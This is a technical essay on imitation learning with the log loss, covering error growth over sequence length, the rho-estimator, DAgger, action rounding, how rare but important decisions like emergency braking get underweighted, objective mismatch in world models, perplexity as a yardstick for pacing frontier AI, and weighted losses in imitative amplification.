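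Gladstone and colleagues show that a smoothed version of this objective is still maximum likelihood, but for a distribution with up to K peaks instead of one. In one image-generation test, raising K from 1 to 25 improved the FID, a measure of distance from real images, from 62.5 to 54.6. In behavior cloning on five simulated robot tasks, a policy trained with ten candidates matched or slightly beat a standard diffusion policy, succeeding 74% of the time versus 72% on one of the harder tasks. It needed one pass through the network per decision, while the diffusion policy needed 100. However, training with ten candidates took about four times as much computation per step as training with one.

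The version used in training keeps only the closest candidate, so it need not preserve how often each behavior occurs. Suppose 90% of drivers pass an obstacle on the left and 10% on the right, and the model trains with squared error on the best of ten candidates. A recording adds a large loss only if all ten candidates pass on the opposite side from the recorded driver. If a share w of candidates go left, the expected loss is roughly proportional to 0.9(1 − w)¹⁰ + 0.1w¹⁰, which is lowest at w = 0.56. The car would stay clear of the obstacle, but it would pass on the right 44% of the time instead of 10%.

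The evidence is thinner for text. Using eight candidates gave a small language model that fills in masked words a better trade-off between predictable and varied output. Gladstone and colleagues found models that write one token at a time harder to improve, and report only modest early gains in how much those models learn from a given amount of data. They suggest that a random input fits less naturally into such models, which also suffer less from having too few peaks.

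## How errors grow with sequence length

The log loss averages over contexts that the demonstrator produced, but an imitator acts on the results of its own earlier actions. Its mistakes therefore tend to multiply as sequences get longer, which is called *error amplification*.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, gave the first analysis of how regret grows quadratically with sequence length when one error spoils every later step. If an imitator errs with probability 0.001 at each step, the expected number of spoiled steps is 4.9 in a sequence of 100 steps and 18.8 in a sequence of 200.

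Foster and colleagues showed that log-loss training escapes this growth when the model class contains the demonstrator. Rohatgi and colleagues ask what happens when it does not. They compare the learned model with the best one in the class, using squared Hellinger distance over whole sequences:

$$D^2(\hat q,p)\;\le\;C\cdot\min_{q\in\Pi}D^2(q,p)\;+\;\text{an error that vanishes as data grow}$$

Here q̂ is the learned model and Π is the model class. The factor C is the *approximation ratio*. If C is 1, then with enough data the learner does as well as the best model in Π. If C grows with H, longer sequences amplify errors.

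### When the log loss picks the worse model

Suppose drivers make trips of 100 steps and choose the left or right lane at each step. They keep right, except on one trip in 1,000, when roadworks close the right lane for the whole trip. It rains on 20% of trips, but this doesn't affect which lane they choose. The imitator can see the rain and the roadworks, but its developers have only two models to choose from.

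| | Drivers | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trips (79.9%) | right throughout | right throughout | right throughout |
| Rain (20%) | right throughout | right throughout | left at the first step with probability 0.2, then right |
| Roadworks (0.1%) | left throughout | left with probability 0.1 at each step | left throughout |
| Excess log loss per trip (nats) | 0 | 0.230 | 0.045 |
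| Squared Hellinger distance | 0 | 0.0020 | 0.0422 |
| Trips with a wrong lane | 0 | 0.1% | 4% |

The log loss selects model B, which is 21 times as far from the drivers in squared Hellinger distance and goes wrong on 40 times as many trips. More recordings would not change this, because the losses in the table are already averages over unlimited data.

The cause is that one wrong lane ruins the trip, but the log loss adds 2.3 nats for each of the 100 steps. Model A almost certainly takes a wrong lane within the first few steps of the roadworks. The Hellinger distance has an upper limit, so it counts the whole trip as about one error.

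Minimizing the log loss would select model A on trips of 19 steps or fewer. At 100 steps, it would select model B even if it rained on every trip without roadworks, and the car would then go wrong on about 20% of its trips. Rohatgi and colleagues use the same three contexts and two models in their proof, and make rain more common in proportion to H. The best model's squared distance from the demonstrator is then about ε², while that of the model with the lowest log loss is of order ε²H, up to the maximum possible.

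Without some limit on how small a model's probabilities can be, the approximation ratio can be arbitrarily large even for short sequences. If model A gave the left lane a probability of 10^(−100) at the roadworks, a single step would have as large an effect as the 100 steps do here.

### Upper and lower bounds

Let W be the largest ratio between the demonstrator's probability for an action and any candidate model's probability for it, in any context. If every candidate gives every action a probability of at least 1/50, for example, then W is at most 50. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that with n recordings, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the log loss selects a model that satisfies, up to a constant factor,

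$$D^2(\hat q,p)\;\lesssim\;\frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)+\ln W\,\ln(1/\delta)}{n}+\frac{H\ln W}{\delta}\cdot\min_{q\in\Pi}D^2(q,p)$$

The first term shrinks with more recordings, while the second depends on the model class. The second term has a factor of ln W because the KL at a single step can be about ln W times the squared Hellinger distance at that step. It has a factor of H because the distance at each step can be about as large as the distance between whole sequences, and the log loss adds up H of them. Earlier analyses of maximum likelihood measured the gap between whole sequences by the χ²-divergence, which averages the ratio p/q instead of its logarithm. Converting that to Hellinger distance would give a factor of about W^H.

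They also prove that the approximation ratio is at least of order H for every method that chooses a model one step at a time, even if the method knows the demonstrator's distribution exactly up to the current step. This includes any method that minimizes a sum of per-token losses, provided the model has separate parameters for each step.

In the proof, the demonstrator always writes the same secret string of H bits and ignores the context, which is another string of H bits chosen at random. At each step, the learner picks a rule with a guess at the entire secret. The rule writes the next bit of its guess, but fails in the one context that equals the guess. The best model uses the true secret as its guess at every step, so it fails in one context out of 2^H. A step-by-step learner has only the bits so far, so its guess about the next bit is wrong half the time. After each wrong guess it must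 switch to a new one, which adds another context where the model fails.

With 20 steps, the best model fails in one of 1,048,576 contexts, and the learner fails in at least 10.5 on average. The theorem's main weakness, which Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge, is that the best model's error is exponentially small, so the learner can be H times worse and still be nearly perfect. They leave open whether a similar example exists with larger errors. The lane example is more worrying in practice because there the log loss turns a small error into a large one, but it applies only to the log loss.

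The approximation ratio is also uninformative when every model in the class is far from the demonstrator. Suppose the best language model has a squared Hellinger distance of only 0.005 from human writers at each token, whatever the preceding text. Over 1,000 tokens, its squared distance is 1.84. The maximum is 2, so every other model in the class would be about as bad by this measure. Rohatgi and colleagues therefore question whether this measure of misspecification is meaningful for language-model pretraining.

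Some experiments suggest that misspecification matters more than shortage of data. *To Distill or Decide* (2025), a study of learning under partial observation, found that behavior cloning's error depended strongly on the horizon, whereas Foster and colleagues had found little dependence in similar tasks when the imitator could represent its demonstrator. These were separate experiments, so other differences between them may contribute to the contrast.

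### Comparing whole sequences

Error amplification is avoidable in principle. The *ρ-estimator*, which the statisticians Baraud and Birgé developed with a colleague, compares candidate models on whole sequences and limits the influence of each one. For recordings x¹ to xⁿ, it selects

$$\hat q=\arg\min_{q\in\Pi}\;\max_{q'\in\Pi}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tau\!\left(\frac{q(x^i)}{q'(x^i)}\right),\qquad \tau(r)=\frac{1-\sqrt r}{1+\sqrt r}$$

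The method compares each candidate q with its strongest challenger q′. The function τ is 0 when q and q′ give a recording the same probability, approaches 1 when q′ gives it far more, and approaches −1 when q′ gives it far less.

On a roadworks trip, model A's probability is 10^(−100) times model B's, so τ is almost exactly 1. On a rainy trip, it is 1/0.8 times model B's, and τ is −0.056. Model A's average score against model B is 0.001 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.056 = −0.010, so the ρ-estimator selects model A. Each roadworks trip counted for 230 nats under the log loss, but here it can count for at most 1.

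Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the ρ-estimator's approximation ratio is at most 68, whatever the horizon. When the class contains the demonstrator, the estimator needs about as few recordings as the log loss does.

But training a large network this way is impractical. For each candidate, the learner has to search the whole model class for the strongest challenger. The ratio also covers a whole sequence, so the objective does not split into one term per token. If two language models differ by 0.1 nats per token on a text of 1,000 tokens, the ratio is e^100 and τ is within 10^(−21) of −1. Small changes to either model then barely change the score, so the gradient is too small to be much use for training.

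Rohatgi and colleagues study whether an efficient algorithm can get the same guarantee for *autoregressive linear models*, in which each token's score is a weighted sum of fixed features, as in a language model with every layer frozen except the last. Training these models with the log loss is computationally easy. But under a standard cryptographic assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve a constant approximation ratio, or even one that grows like a power of ln H. The assumption is that it is computationally hard to find a hidden subset of positions in a bit string from random example strings, each labeled with whether the hidden positions contain an odd number of ones, when some of the labels are wrong.

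The result does not rule out a ratio such as √H. For models with only two tokens, Rohatgi and colleagues give an algorithm that learns blocks of K tokens at a time and reduces the ratio to about H/K. With blocks of 10, the ratio for a sequence of 1,000 tokens would be of order 100 instead of 1,000. However, the data and computation required rise at least exponentially with K.

### Two practical repairs

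The upper bound for the log loss has two weaknesses besides its dependence on H, and both are easier to remedy. The first is the division by δ, which reflects the risk that one unusual recording decides the outcome. Suppose roadworks occur on only one trip in 10,000 and it rains on all the others. With unlimited data, the log loss would correctly select model A. With only 230 recordings, however, there is a 2.3% chance that they include a roadworks trip. That trip would add 230 nats to model A's loss, while the rainy trips together would add only 51 to model B's, so the log loss would select model B, which goes wrong on 20% of trips.

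The remedy is a form of cross-validation. The developers set aside half the recordings, divide the rest into several parts, and train a separate model on each part with the log loss. They then use the ρ-estimator on the recordings they set aside to choose among the models. If there are six models and each has at least an even chance of being good, the chance that all six are bad is at most 1.6%. The ρ-estimator takes little compute here because it compares only six models.

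The second weakness is the dependence on W. When the demonstrator is another model, developers can often obtain the probability p(a) that it gave to each recorded action. They can then train on the log loss of a mixture,

$$-\ln\big((1-\lambda)\,q(a)+\lambda\,p(a)\big)$$

with λ = 1/(H²n). With 1,000 recordings of 100 steps, λ is 10^(−7), so the loss at any step can exceed the demonstrator's by at most 16.1 nats. A model that gave the left lane a probability of 10^(−100) would otherwise incur 230 nats at a single step.

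Mixing the probabilities of whole sequences removes the factor of H, which neither repair does. The loss on a recording x becomes −ln(½q(x) + ½p(x)), which never exceeds the demonstrator's by more than ln 2. In the original lane example, model A's average loss is then 0.0007 and model B's is 0.021, so training selects model A. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this objective has a constant approximation ratio and needs no search for challengers, but they do not expect it to be efficient to optimize in general. No version of smoothing can be used on recordings of people, because their probabilities are unknown.

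### Rounding the demonstrator's actions

A model that predicts binned steering angles doesn't have to output bell curves, but binning introduces a misspecification of its own. The model learns from recordings which bin the driver's angle fell into, and the car then steers at one representative angle for each bin. Even a model with perfect bin probabilities therefore follows a slightly different path from the driver's, and more data doesn't remove this rounding error. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) analyzes how the error builds up over a sequence.

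Error growth depends largely on whether the physical system dampens small errors. Suppose rounding moves each action by up to 0.5 units, and the effect on the car's position is multiplied by 0.9 at every later step. The car then stays within 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5 units of where it would have been. If the effect is instead multiplied by 1.1, the deviation can reach nearly 69,000 units after 100 steps.

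Cao and Xie assume a damped system and a smooth policy, meaning one whose action probabilities change only a little when the situation changes a little. For rewards of up to 1 per step and an average rounding error of ε_q, the regret is then at most of order

$$H\sqrt{\frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}+H^2\varepsilon_q$$

Only the first term shrinks with more recordings. At each step, rounding puts the car in a slightly different situation, where it has a small chance, proportional to ε_q, of choosing a different action than it would have on the driver's path. There are H steps, and a different choice at any of them can affect the reward for the rest of the trip.

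Equal-width bins limit the rounding error for every possible action. Many robotics teams instead learn a set of representative actions from the recordings, which keeps the rounding error small on average over the demonstrator's actions. For example, a learned set might be accurate to 0.01 degrees for common steering angles but off by 30 degrees for angles that drivers use once in 10,000 steps. Its average error would be only 0.013 degrees. But once rounding has put the car slightly off course, the right correction may be one of the rare angles, where the error is 30 degrees.

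Cao and Xie prove that this kind of failure can be severe even with unlimited data, a smooth demonstrator and a system that dampens errors. In their example without random disturbances, the car loses a fixed fraction of the total reward however small the average rounding error is. With random disturbances, the loss is at least of order H/|ln ε_q|, so reducing ε_q from 0.01 to 0.0001 may only halve it. They recommend equal-width bins over learned ones, particularly for a demonstrator that always takes the same action in the same situation.

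Cao and Xie also propose a method that reduces the rounding term to Hε_q, which they show is the lowest order possible for methods that learn each step from the recordings up to that step. The developers train a second model to predict how the situation changes after each rounded action. The imitator then plans a sequence of actions in this simulation, starting from the real initial situation, and carries it out without checking where it actually is. This keeps the imitator in situations similar to the recordings, but it seems unsuitable for tasks like driving past a pedestrian, because the imitator can't react to what the pedestrian does. Cao and Xie suggest that using the method over short stretches may also make the simulation easier to learn.

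### Letting the demonstrator correct the imitator

Developers can also collect recordings of the contexts that the imitator reaches. Ross and Bagnell proposed training over several rounds while gradually handing control from the expert to the learned policy, and tested the idea on a racing game and Mario Bros. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell followed in 2011 with *DAgger*, short for Dataset Aggregation. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) describes the procedure, which repeats three steps:

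1. The imitator acts, and the developers record the contexts it reaches.
2. The demonstrator labels each context with the action it would have taken there.
3. The developers add these examples to the dataset and train the imitator on all of it.

In the classical analysis, this reduces the growth of errors from quadratic to linear in the horizon. The improvement depends on *recoverability*, which means that the demonstrator could get back on track after a mistake with little loss. If an imitator errs once in 1,000 steps and loses five steps per mistake on average, it loses an average of one step on a 200-step trip, instead of the 18.8 it would lose if it never recovered. If a mistake ruins the rest of the trip whatever anyone does, correction after the mistake doesn't help.

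Correction is most useful when the imitator's limits lead it into situations missing from the recordings. When the parked van hid a pedestrian from the camera, the human driver braked early, so the recordings never showed a pedestrian just ahead of a moving car. An imitator that drives on will soon see one. A demonstrator who labels that image "brake hard" adds the missing example, and the car may still have time to stop.

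Having the demonstrator label the situations the imitator reaches does not help if the imitator cannot use the labels. The memoryless car on its way to the depot sees the same image at the second junction whichever way it turned at the first. A driver labeling those images would say "left" half the time and "right" the other half, so the car would still end up at the locked gate on half its trips.

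Interaction has no general advantage over log-loss cloning when the model class contains a noise-free demonstrator. In practice, interaction helps partly because of misspecification, but Sriraman and colleagues point out that this can't be the only reason, since on-policy distillation also beats supervised training when teacher and student share an architecture. They attribute that advantage to noise in the teacher's choices. In the experiments of *To Distill or Decide*, DAgger's errors grew less with the horizon than behavior cloning's. In the tasks without random disturbances, DAgger got the best results throughout and learned faster than reinforcement learning.

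DAgger needs a demonstrator who can answer questions, and the people who wrote the text in a web corpus are not available to do so. *Inverse reinforcement learning* needs only recordings of the demonstrator and practice for the imitator. It learns a reward that separates the demonstrator's behavior from the imitator's, then trains the imitator to earn that reward, so the imitator learns which of its mistakes cause trouble later. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch et al., 2024) applied the idea to language models with between 250 million and 3 billion parameters. One of its methods needs no practice, because it adds to the log loss a penalty that links each token to the expected value of what follows. On school mathematics and news summaries, the models performed slightly better than those trained with the log loss, and their answers were more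 varied.

Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) argue in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* that an imitator that cannot copy the demonstrator exactly has to practice, because it can learn which of its inevitable mistakes are serious only by practicing. Exact copying can be impossible even for a robot that people operate by remote control, because wear and manufacturing differences make two robots of the same model move differently.

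The imitator needs less practice if it starts from situations in the demonstrations instead of always from the beginning. But a humanoid robot may learn to finish a backflip from the halfway point without being able to reach that point. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues therefore add starting points that the imitator is more likely to be able to reach, taken from less skilled behavior such as imperfect robot demonstrations. They prove that this improves the result when the added situations cover the ones that the best policy available to the imitator would visit.

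## How the loss divides errors between common and rare decisions

An imitator that cannot copy its demonstrator exactly will make mistakes somewhere, and the log loss determines where. Let d(c) be the fraction of the demonstrator's decisions that occur in context c. The chain rule for sequences split the excess loss by step. Collecting its terms by context instead, and averaging over decisions, gives

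$$\text{excess loss}=\sum_c d(c)\sum_a p(a\mid c)\ln\frac{p(a\mid c)}{q(a\mid c)}=\sum_c d(c)\,KL\big(p(\cdot\mid c)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid c)\big)$$

Each context contributes its frequency times the imitator's divergence from the demonstrator there. The formula does not depend on what happens after the action. Drifting out of the lane on an empty road adds as much to the loss as drifting in front of a truck, if the two situations are equally common and the imitator is equally likely to drift in both.

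### The car that rarely brakes

Suppose one driving decision in 100,000 is an emergency in which the demonstrator always brakes, and the imitator gives braking a probability of only 5%. The KL divergence in that context is −ln 0.05, or 3.0 nats, so emergencies add 0.00003 nats per decision to the loss. Improving ordinary steering by 0.001 nats per decision would lower the loss about 33 times as much as fixing the braking. At one decision per second, an emergency occurs about once in 28 hours of driving, and the imitator fails to brake in 19 out of 20 emergencies.

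To compare loss with harm, suppose a missed emergency costs $100,000 on average, and imperfect steering costs $1,000 per million decisions for each 0.01 nats of excess loss. Three imitators then compare as follows.

| Steering | Excess loss from steering | Probability of braking in an emergency | Total excess loss | Missed emergencies per million decisions | Cost per million decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
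| Smoothest | 0.009 | 5% | 0.00903 | 9.5 | $950,900 |
| Middling | 0.010 | 99% | 0.01000 | 0.1 | $11,000 |
| Roughest | 0.012 | 99.9% | 0.01200 | 0.01 | $2,200 |

The ranking by loss is the reverse of the ranking by cost. The prices are invented, but the imitator with the lowest loss would still be the most expensive even if imperfect steering cost a thousand times as much.

The log loss does penalize extreme omissions. If the imitator gave braking a probability below e^(−100), the emergencies would add more to the loss than the 0.001 nats from steering, but at any higher probability they add less. In the lane example, rare roadworks dominated the loss because model A was wrong at 100 steps in a row, whereas an emergency stop is a single decision.

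Testing on held-out recordings would probably not expose the problem either. A test set of 10,000 decisions has a 90% chance of containing no emergencies, in which case the smoothest imitator would look best.

Even with unlimited data, a model with limited capacity can learn to brake for a pedestrian only 5% of the time. Suppose it cannot distinguish a pedestrian stepping out from a plastic bag blowing across the road. Bags are 19 times as common, and drivers always brake for pedestrians and never for bags. The model then minimizes log loss by braking one time in 20 in both situations. Learning to tell them apart would lower the loss by 0.00004 nats per decision. If the same parameters could instead lower it by 0.001 nats through better steering, training would use them for steering. A developer would want a model with this defect to brake every time if a crash is more than 19 times as bad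 as a needless stop.

Stopping training early has a similar effect. The gradient on the score for braking is large in an emergency (0.95 in the example), but only one training example in 100,000 is an emergency.

### One word in a leaflet

A patient leaflet of 500 tokens includes the warning "do not take with alcohol". A model that omits the "not" half the time adds 0.693 nats to the leaflet's loss, or 0.0014 nats per token. The harmless imitator that used "but" and "however" equally often added 0.368 nats at each such choice, so two of those choices add more loss than omitting the "not" half the time.

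The same problem arises with digits. Suppose a worked solution has 300 tokens and ends in a three-digit answer that the demonstrator always gets right. A model that gives each correct digit a probability of 0.8 gets the answer right 51% of the time, and its errors on the digits add 0.67 nats to its loss. A model that is perfect on the digits but 0.01 nats worse than the demonstrator on each of the other 297 tokens has an excess loss of 2.97 nats. This is more than four times as high, even though the second model always gets the answer right.

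Developers can measure how much a token matters by having a model continue the text many times from just before the token and from just after it. If 80% of the continuations from before the token reach the right answer and 20% of those from after it do, the token lowered the chance of success by 60 percentage points. The token's log loss does not measure this change, so a token with a loss of 0.693 nats may decide the answer or only change the style.

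*Perplexity* is e raised to the average log loss per token, so it averages over tokens in the same way. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* proves that if a compact transformer (the type of network behind most language models) predicts any sequence accurately and confidently, there must be another sequence that the model gets wrong despite having very low perplexity on it. The theorem shows only that such sequences exist, not how often they occur in ordinary text.

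### Better predictions without better control

Researchers have studied the gap between likelihood and performance most closely in *model-based reinforcement learning*, where the model predicts the environment instead of a demonstrator. The model learns, usually by maximum likelihood, which state follows each state and action, and a planner then uses it to search for actions with high predicted reward. Its excess loss is again a sum over state-action pairs of frequency times divergence.

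Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, gave the name *objective mismatch* to the problem of optimizing one objective in the hope of improving another. They trained 1,000 models of cartpole, in which a moving cart balances a pole, and 2,400 of half-cheetah, a simulated running robot. On recordings of expert control, models with higher likelihood tended to earn more reward. On data that covered all possible states, they found no clear trend. The formula would lead us to expect this, because most of those states never come up under a good controller but still count toward the average.

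They also attacked one cartpole model, adjusting only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to reduce the reward without reducing the likelihood. The reward fell from 176 to 98 while the likelihood rose slightly. The plans made with the original and altered models looked similar except at one moment, when a small change in the predictions had a large effect on the outcome. The attack shows only that such models exist. The scatter among the 1,000 normally trained models is more relevant to developers because it shows what ordinary training produces.

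The website that accompanies the paper, *mbrl mismatch*, describes the effect of adding extra transitions from one region of the state space. The model uses more of its capacity on that region and its average loss falls, even if the region is irrelevant to the task.

There is a theoretical reason for using likelihood anyway. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, cite a bound on how far a policy's predicted reward can be from its real reward. For the policy that collected the data, the bound is

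$$\frac{\sqrt2\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

where ε limits the model's excess loss per step, R_max is the largest reward per step and γ discounts later rewards. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the total reward cannot exceed 100. The bound rules something out only when ε is below about 0.00005 nats. At 0.00003 nats, which is what the missed braking added to the loss, the prediction could still be off by 77. So likelihood does guarantee performance, but only at losses that few models will reach.

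Objective mismatch has returned with world models, large networks that predict video, text or abstract representations of an environment. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, argue that researchers have not used the tools that earlier work developed for this problem. They note that a model accurate only where the task requires it can support strong control.

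In *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance in JEPA World Models*, Cheung and He (2026) continued training an existing world model and tested it after each pass through the data. On a block-pushing task, the first pass cut the error in predicting the next state by 32% and raised planning success from 90.0% to 94.4%. The next four passes cut the error by a further 11%, but success hardly changed. Across the 15 checkpoints from the first pass onward, the correlation between error and success was −0.010. On a navigation task, success fell by 0.7 percentage points while the error fell by 93%. Each test used only 50 trajectories, too few to detect effects smaller than about 4 to 7 percentage points. The model also minimizes an error between representations, not a log loss.

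*Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) tested language-model agents in text environments. Some agents learned to predict what they would actually see after an action, and others learned from mismatched observations. In three settings, the mismatch lowered prediction accuracy by 15.3% to 61.6% but changed first-attempt success by at most 2.75%. The benefit to these agents therefore came mostly from something other than the content of the predictions.

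Gaps between prediction and control can also come from sources other than how errors are distributed. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three checkpoints of one world model and found that the most accurate were best at reaching nearby goals, while the least accurate was best at reaching distant ones. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) followed up on the same model, which reached 94% of goals 25 steps away and 26% of goals 100 steps away. It traced the failure to the planner's objective and concluded that the model needed no improvement.

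*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) is the closest match to the braking example. In it, a language model writes a game's rules as a program, and researchers check the program against sampled transitions. A program that gets one rare rule wrong can pass the check and still lose games, because correct transitions far outnumber the wrong ones. If the rule applied to one transition in 100,000, a check of 10,000 transitions would miss it about 90% of the time, just as the held-out driving data missed the emergencies.

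Models that imitate people can have a similar problem when developers use them as simulated partners for training robots. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) points out that developers usually judge these models by how closely they resemble recorded people rather than by how much the robot learns from them.

### Average loss as a yardstick for capability

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using the average loss to compare frontier models. He argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most AI methods use an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data, so progress on prediction is the thing to track. He suggested that developers agree on limits, based partly on perplexity, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

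Pachocki also published OpenAI's losses. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, describe the data as the log-perplexity of 13 base models (models before reinforcement learning) on held-out text from OpenAI's codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 per year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 per year.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls the loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objects that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports his comparison of OpenAI's models. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have losses between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and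 149 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.876, but scores only 137. Kaplan concludes that loss "tends to give a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

This comparison shows that later training can add a great deal of ability that a loss measured earlier cannot reflect. It does not show that the loss is a poor measure of what pretraining achieves. GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o are both chat models without the heavy reinforcement learning of o1 and o3, and between those two the model with the lower loss has the higher score. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers rewards the outcome, so it concentrates training on the tokens that decide the answer, which may be part of why it raised the scores so much.

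In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to separate the two sources of progress using 19 open models released between January 2025 and July 2026. A formula based on the base model's log-perplexity and the release date predicted capability scores well (R² = 0.90). At a fixed perplexity, scores still rose 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year at the open-model frontier. Ivanov is unsure whether this would hold for closed models, or under a cap that forced developers to find other ways to improve.

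The choice of test text is a separate difficulty because it sets the weights d(c). Suppose model A has an excess loss of 0.20 on code and 0.10 on prose, while model B has 0.10 on code and 0.15 on prose. Model B is better on a test that is 90% code (0.105 against 0.19), and model A is better on a test that is 90% prose (0.11 against 0.145). Ivanov measured perplexity on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture, and the main result hardly changed. So the choice may matter little for broad categories of text, but it could still matter for a narrow skill. An error like the missed braking would add only 0.00003 to the loss, and OpenAI quotes its losses to three decimal places.

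Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list the difficulties that Pachocki acknowledged: losses are hard to compare between developers, are detached from evaluations that people can act on, omit progress outside pretraining, and have an unknown minimum. They still support the proposal as one measure among several, but add that developers could game it. A model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity, yet could be extremely capable. This is the reverse of the braking example, because a nearly harmless omission makes the loss infinite.

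### Does scale solve the problem?

Every term in the decomposition is zero or positive, so the total is zero only if every term is. At the optimum, the imitator therefore brakes in emergencies exactly as often as the demonstrator does, however rare emergencies are. Larger models and more data shrink the terms, so continued scaling should eventually correct the braking errors too.

If the total excess loss is K̄ per decision, the KL in context c can be as high as K̄/d(c). For the smoothest imitator, this limit is about 900 nats in an emergency, which is too high to guarantee anything. To guarantee that the car brakes 99% of the time, the total would have to fall to 0.0000001 nats per decision, 90,000 times lower than its current value. Developers could not confirm that they had reached this level, because they don't know the drivers' entropy.

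A guarantee covers the worst case, and the actual errors may shrink much sooner. If every term in the excess loss shrank by the same factor, a 300-fold reduction would raise the probability of braking from 5% to 99%. The amount of data this takes depends on the exponent in the scaling formula. It takes 300 times as much data if the excess loss is inversely proportional to the amount of data, and about 170 million times as much if ten times the data only halves the excess loss.

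Counting emergencies gives a more hopeful estimate for a learner that can recognize them. Suppose the learner starts with one imaginary observation of braking and one of not braking. After n recorded emergencies, it fails to brake with probability 1/(n + 2), so 98 emergencies are enough for it to brake 99% of the time. Recording that many takes about 2,700 hours of driving at one decision per second. Waymo's 447,000 hours would contain about 16,000 emergencies, and the learner would fail to brake in about one emergency in 16,000.

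This assumes all emergencies are alike. If they come in 1,000 equally common kinds and the learner treats each kind separately, it sees about 16 of each and fails 5.6% of the time. Real networks do better when examples of a child running out help them respond to a cyclist swerving, and worse when they confuse a pedestrian with a plastic bag. More data won't correct that confusion unless the model also becomes able to distinguish the two.

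Cheung and He's world-model experiment is a small test of whether performance in rare situations catches up with performance in common ones. They grouped the block's starting positions by how much training data covered them. Before the extra training, planning succeeded 100% of the time from well-covered positions and 80% from sparsely covered ones. The first pass through the data raised success from sparse positions to 89%. Four more passes reduced the average prediction error further, but success ended at 87.5% from sparse positions and 98% from well-covered ones.

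## Weighting the loss by importance

Developers who care more about some decisions than others can multiply the log loss on each one by a weight. Whether this is still imitation depends on what determines the weight. A *context weight* depends only on the situation the demonstrator faced. An *action weight* depends on what the demonstrator then did. A *confidence weight* depends on the probability the model assigned to the recorded action.

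### Where each weight puts the optimum

Let w̄(a, c) be the average weight on recordings in which the demonstrator took action a in context c. If the weights do not depend on the model, the expected loss in that context is

$$-\sum_a p(a\mid c)\,\bar w(a,c)\,\ln q(a\mid c)$$

Dividing each product p·w̄ by the total of all the products gives a new probability distribution, and the weighted loss is that total times the ordinary log loss on data from the new distribution. By Gibbs' inequality, the minimum is at

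$$q(a\mid c)=\frac{p(a\mid c)\,\bar w(a,c)}{\sum_b p(b\mid c)\,\bar w(b,c)}$$

A context weight is the same for every action, so it cancels and the optimum is still q = p, provided the weight is positive. A weight of zero leaves the imitator unconstrained in that context. The excess loss becomes the sum of d(c)·w(c)·KL over contexts, so the weights affect where an imperfect imitator makes its errors. For the car that rarely braked, a weight of 1,000 on emergencies raises their contribution from 0.00003 to 0.03 nats, which is 30 times the reduction in loss from better steering.

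Action weights do not cancel, so they can move the optimum away from the demonstrator. Suppose drivers brake 10% of the time in some context, and the developers give braking ten times the weight of every other action. Braking then counts for 0.1 × 10 = 1 and the other actions for 0.9 in total, so the optimal imitator brakes 1/1.9, or 53%, of the time. With more recordings, the trained imitator approaches 53% rather than 10%. The weights don't change the optimum if the demonstrator always takes the same action in a given context, because that action's share stays at 100%.

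If the loss weights each action by e^(βU(a)), where U is the proxy reward, the optimal imitator is exactly the policy that maximizes the proxy under a KL penalty. Suppose an operator takes the disastrous action C once in 10,000 times. At β = 100, the optimal imitator would take it 76% of the time. If the developers used the same proxy to weight contexts instead, the optimal imitator would still take C once in 10,000 times.

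Judging forecasts only on extreme events creates the same problem, which Lerch and co-authors call the *forecaster's dilemma*. Scoring only the days when a storm struck gives storms a weight of 1 and all other weather a weight of 0, so the best strategy is to predict a storm every day. Similarly, a developer who compares imitators only on recordings in which the driver braked hard will favor one that always brakes.

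Weights that developers compute from the situation can also change how often the imitator takes each action, if the imitator cannot see the whole situation. The driver passing the parked van braked on the 5% of approaches where a pedestrian stepped out. If developers give those approaches 19 times the usual weight, an imitator that sees only the van will brake on half of all approaches. That may be a better policy than the driver's, but it no longer matches the driver's 5% braking rate.

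One criticism of imitative amplification is that imitation treats all data points alike and cannot concentrate on the important ones. Hubinger replied that developers could select important data points by active learning, or weight the loss by "some outside importance criterion" and still keep "the guarantee of perfect imitation at optimum". Hubinger's case for the scheme relies on this guarantee, which holds for positive weights that depend only on the question put to the human. Weighting by the quality of the human's answer would shift the optimum toward better answers, and the limit would no longer be HCH.

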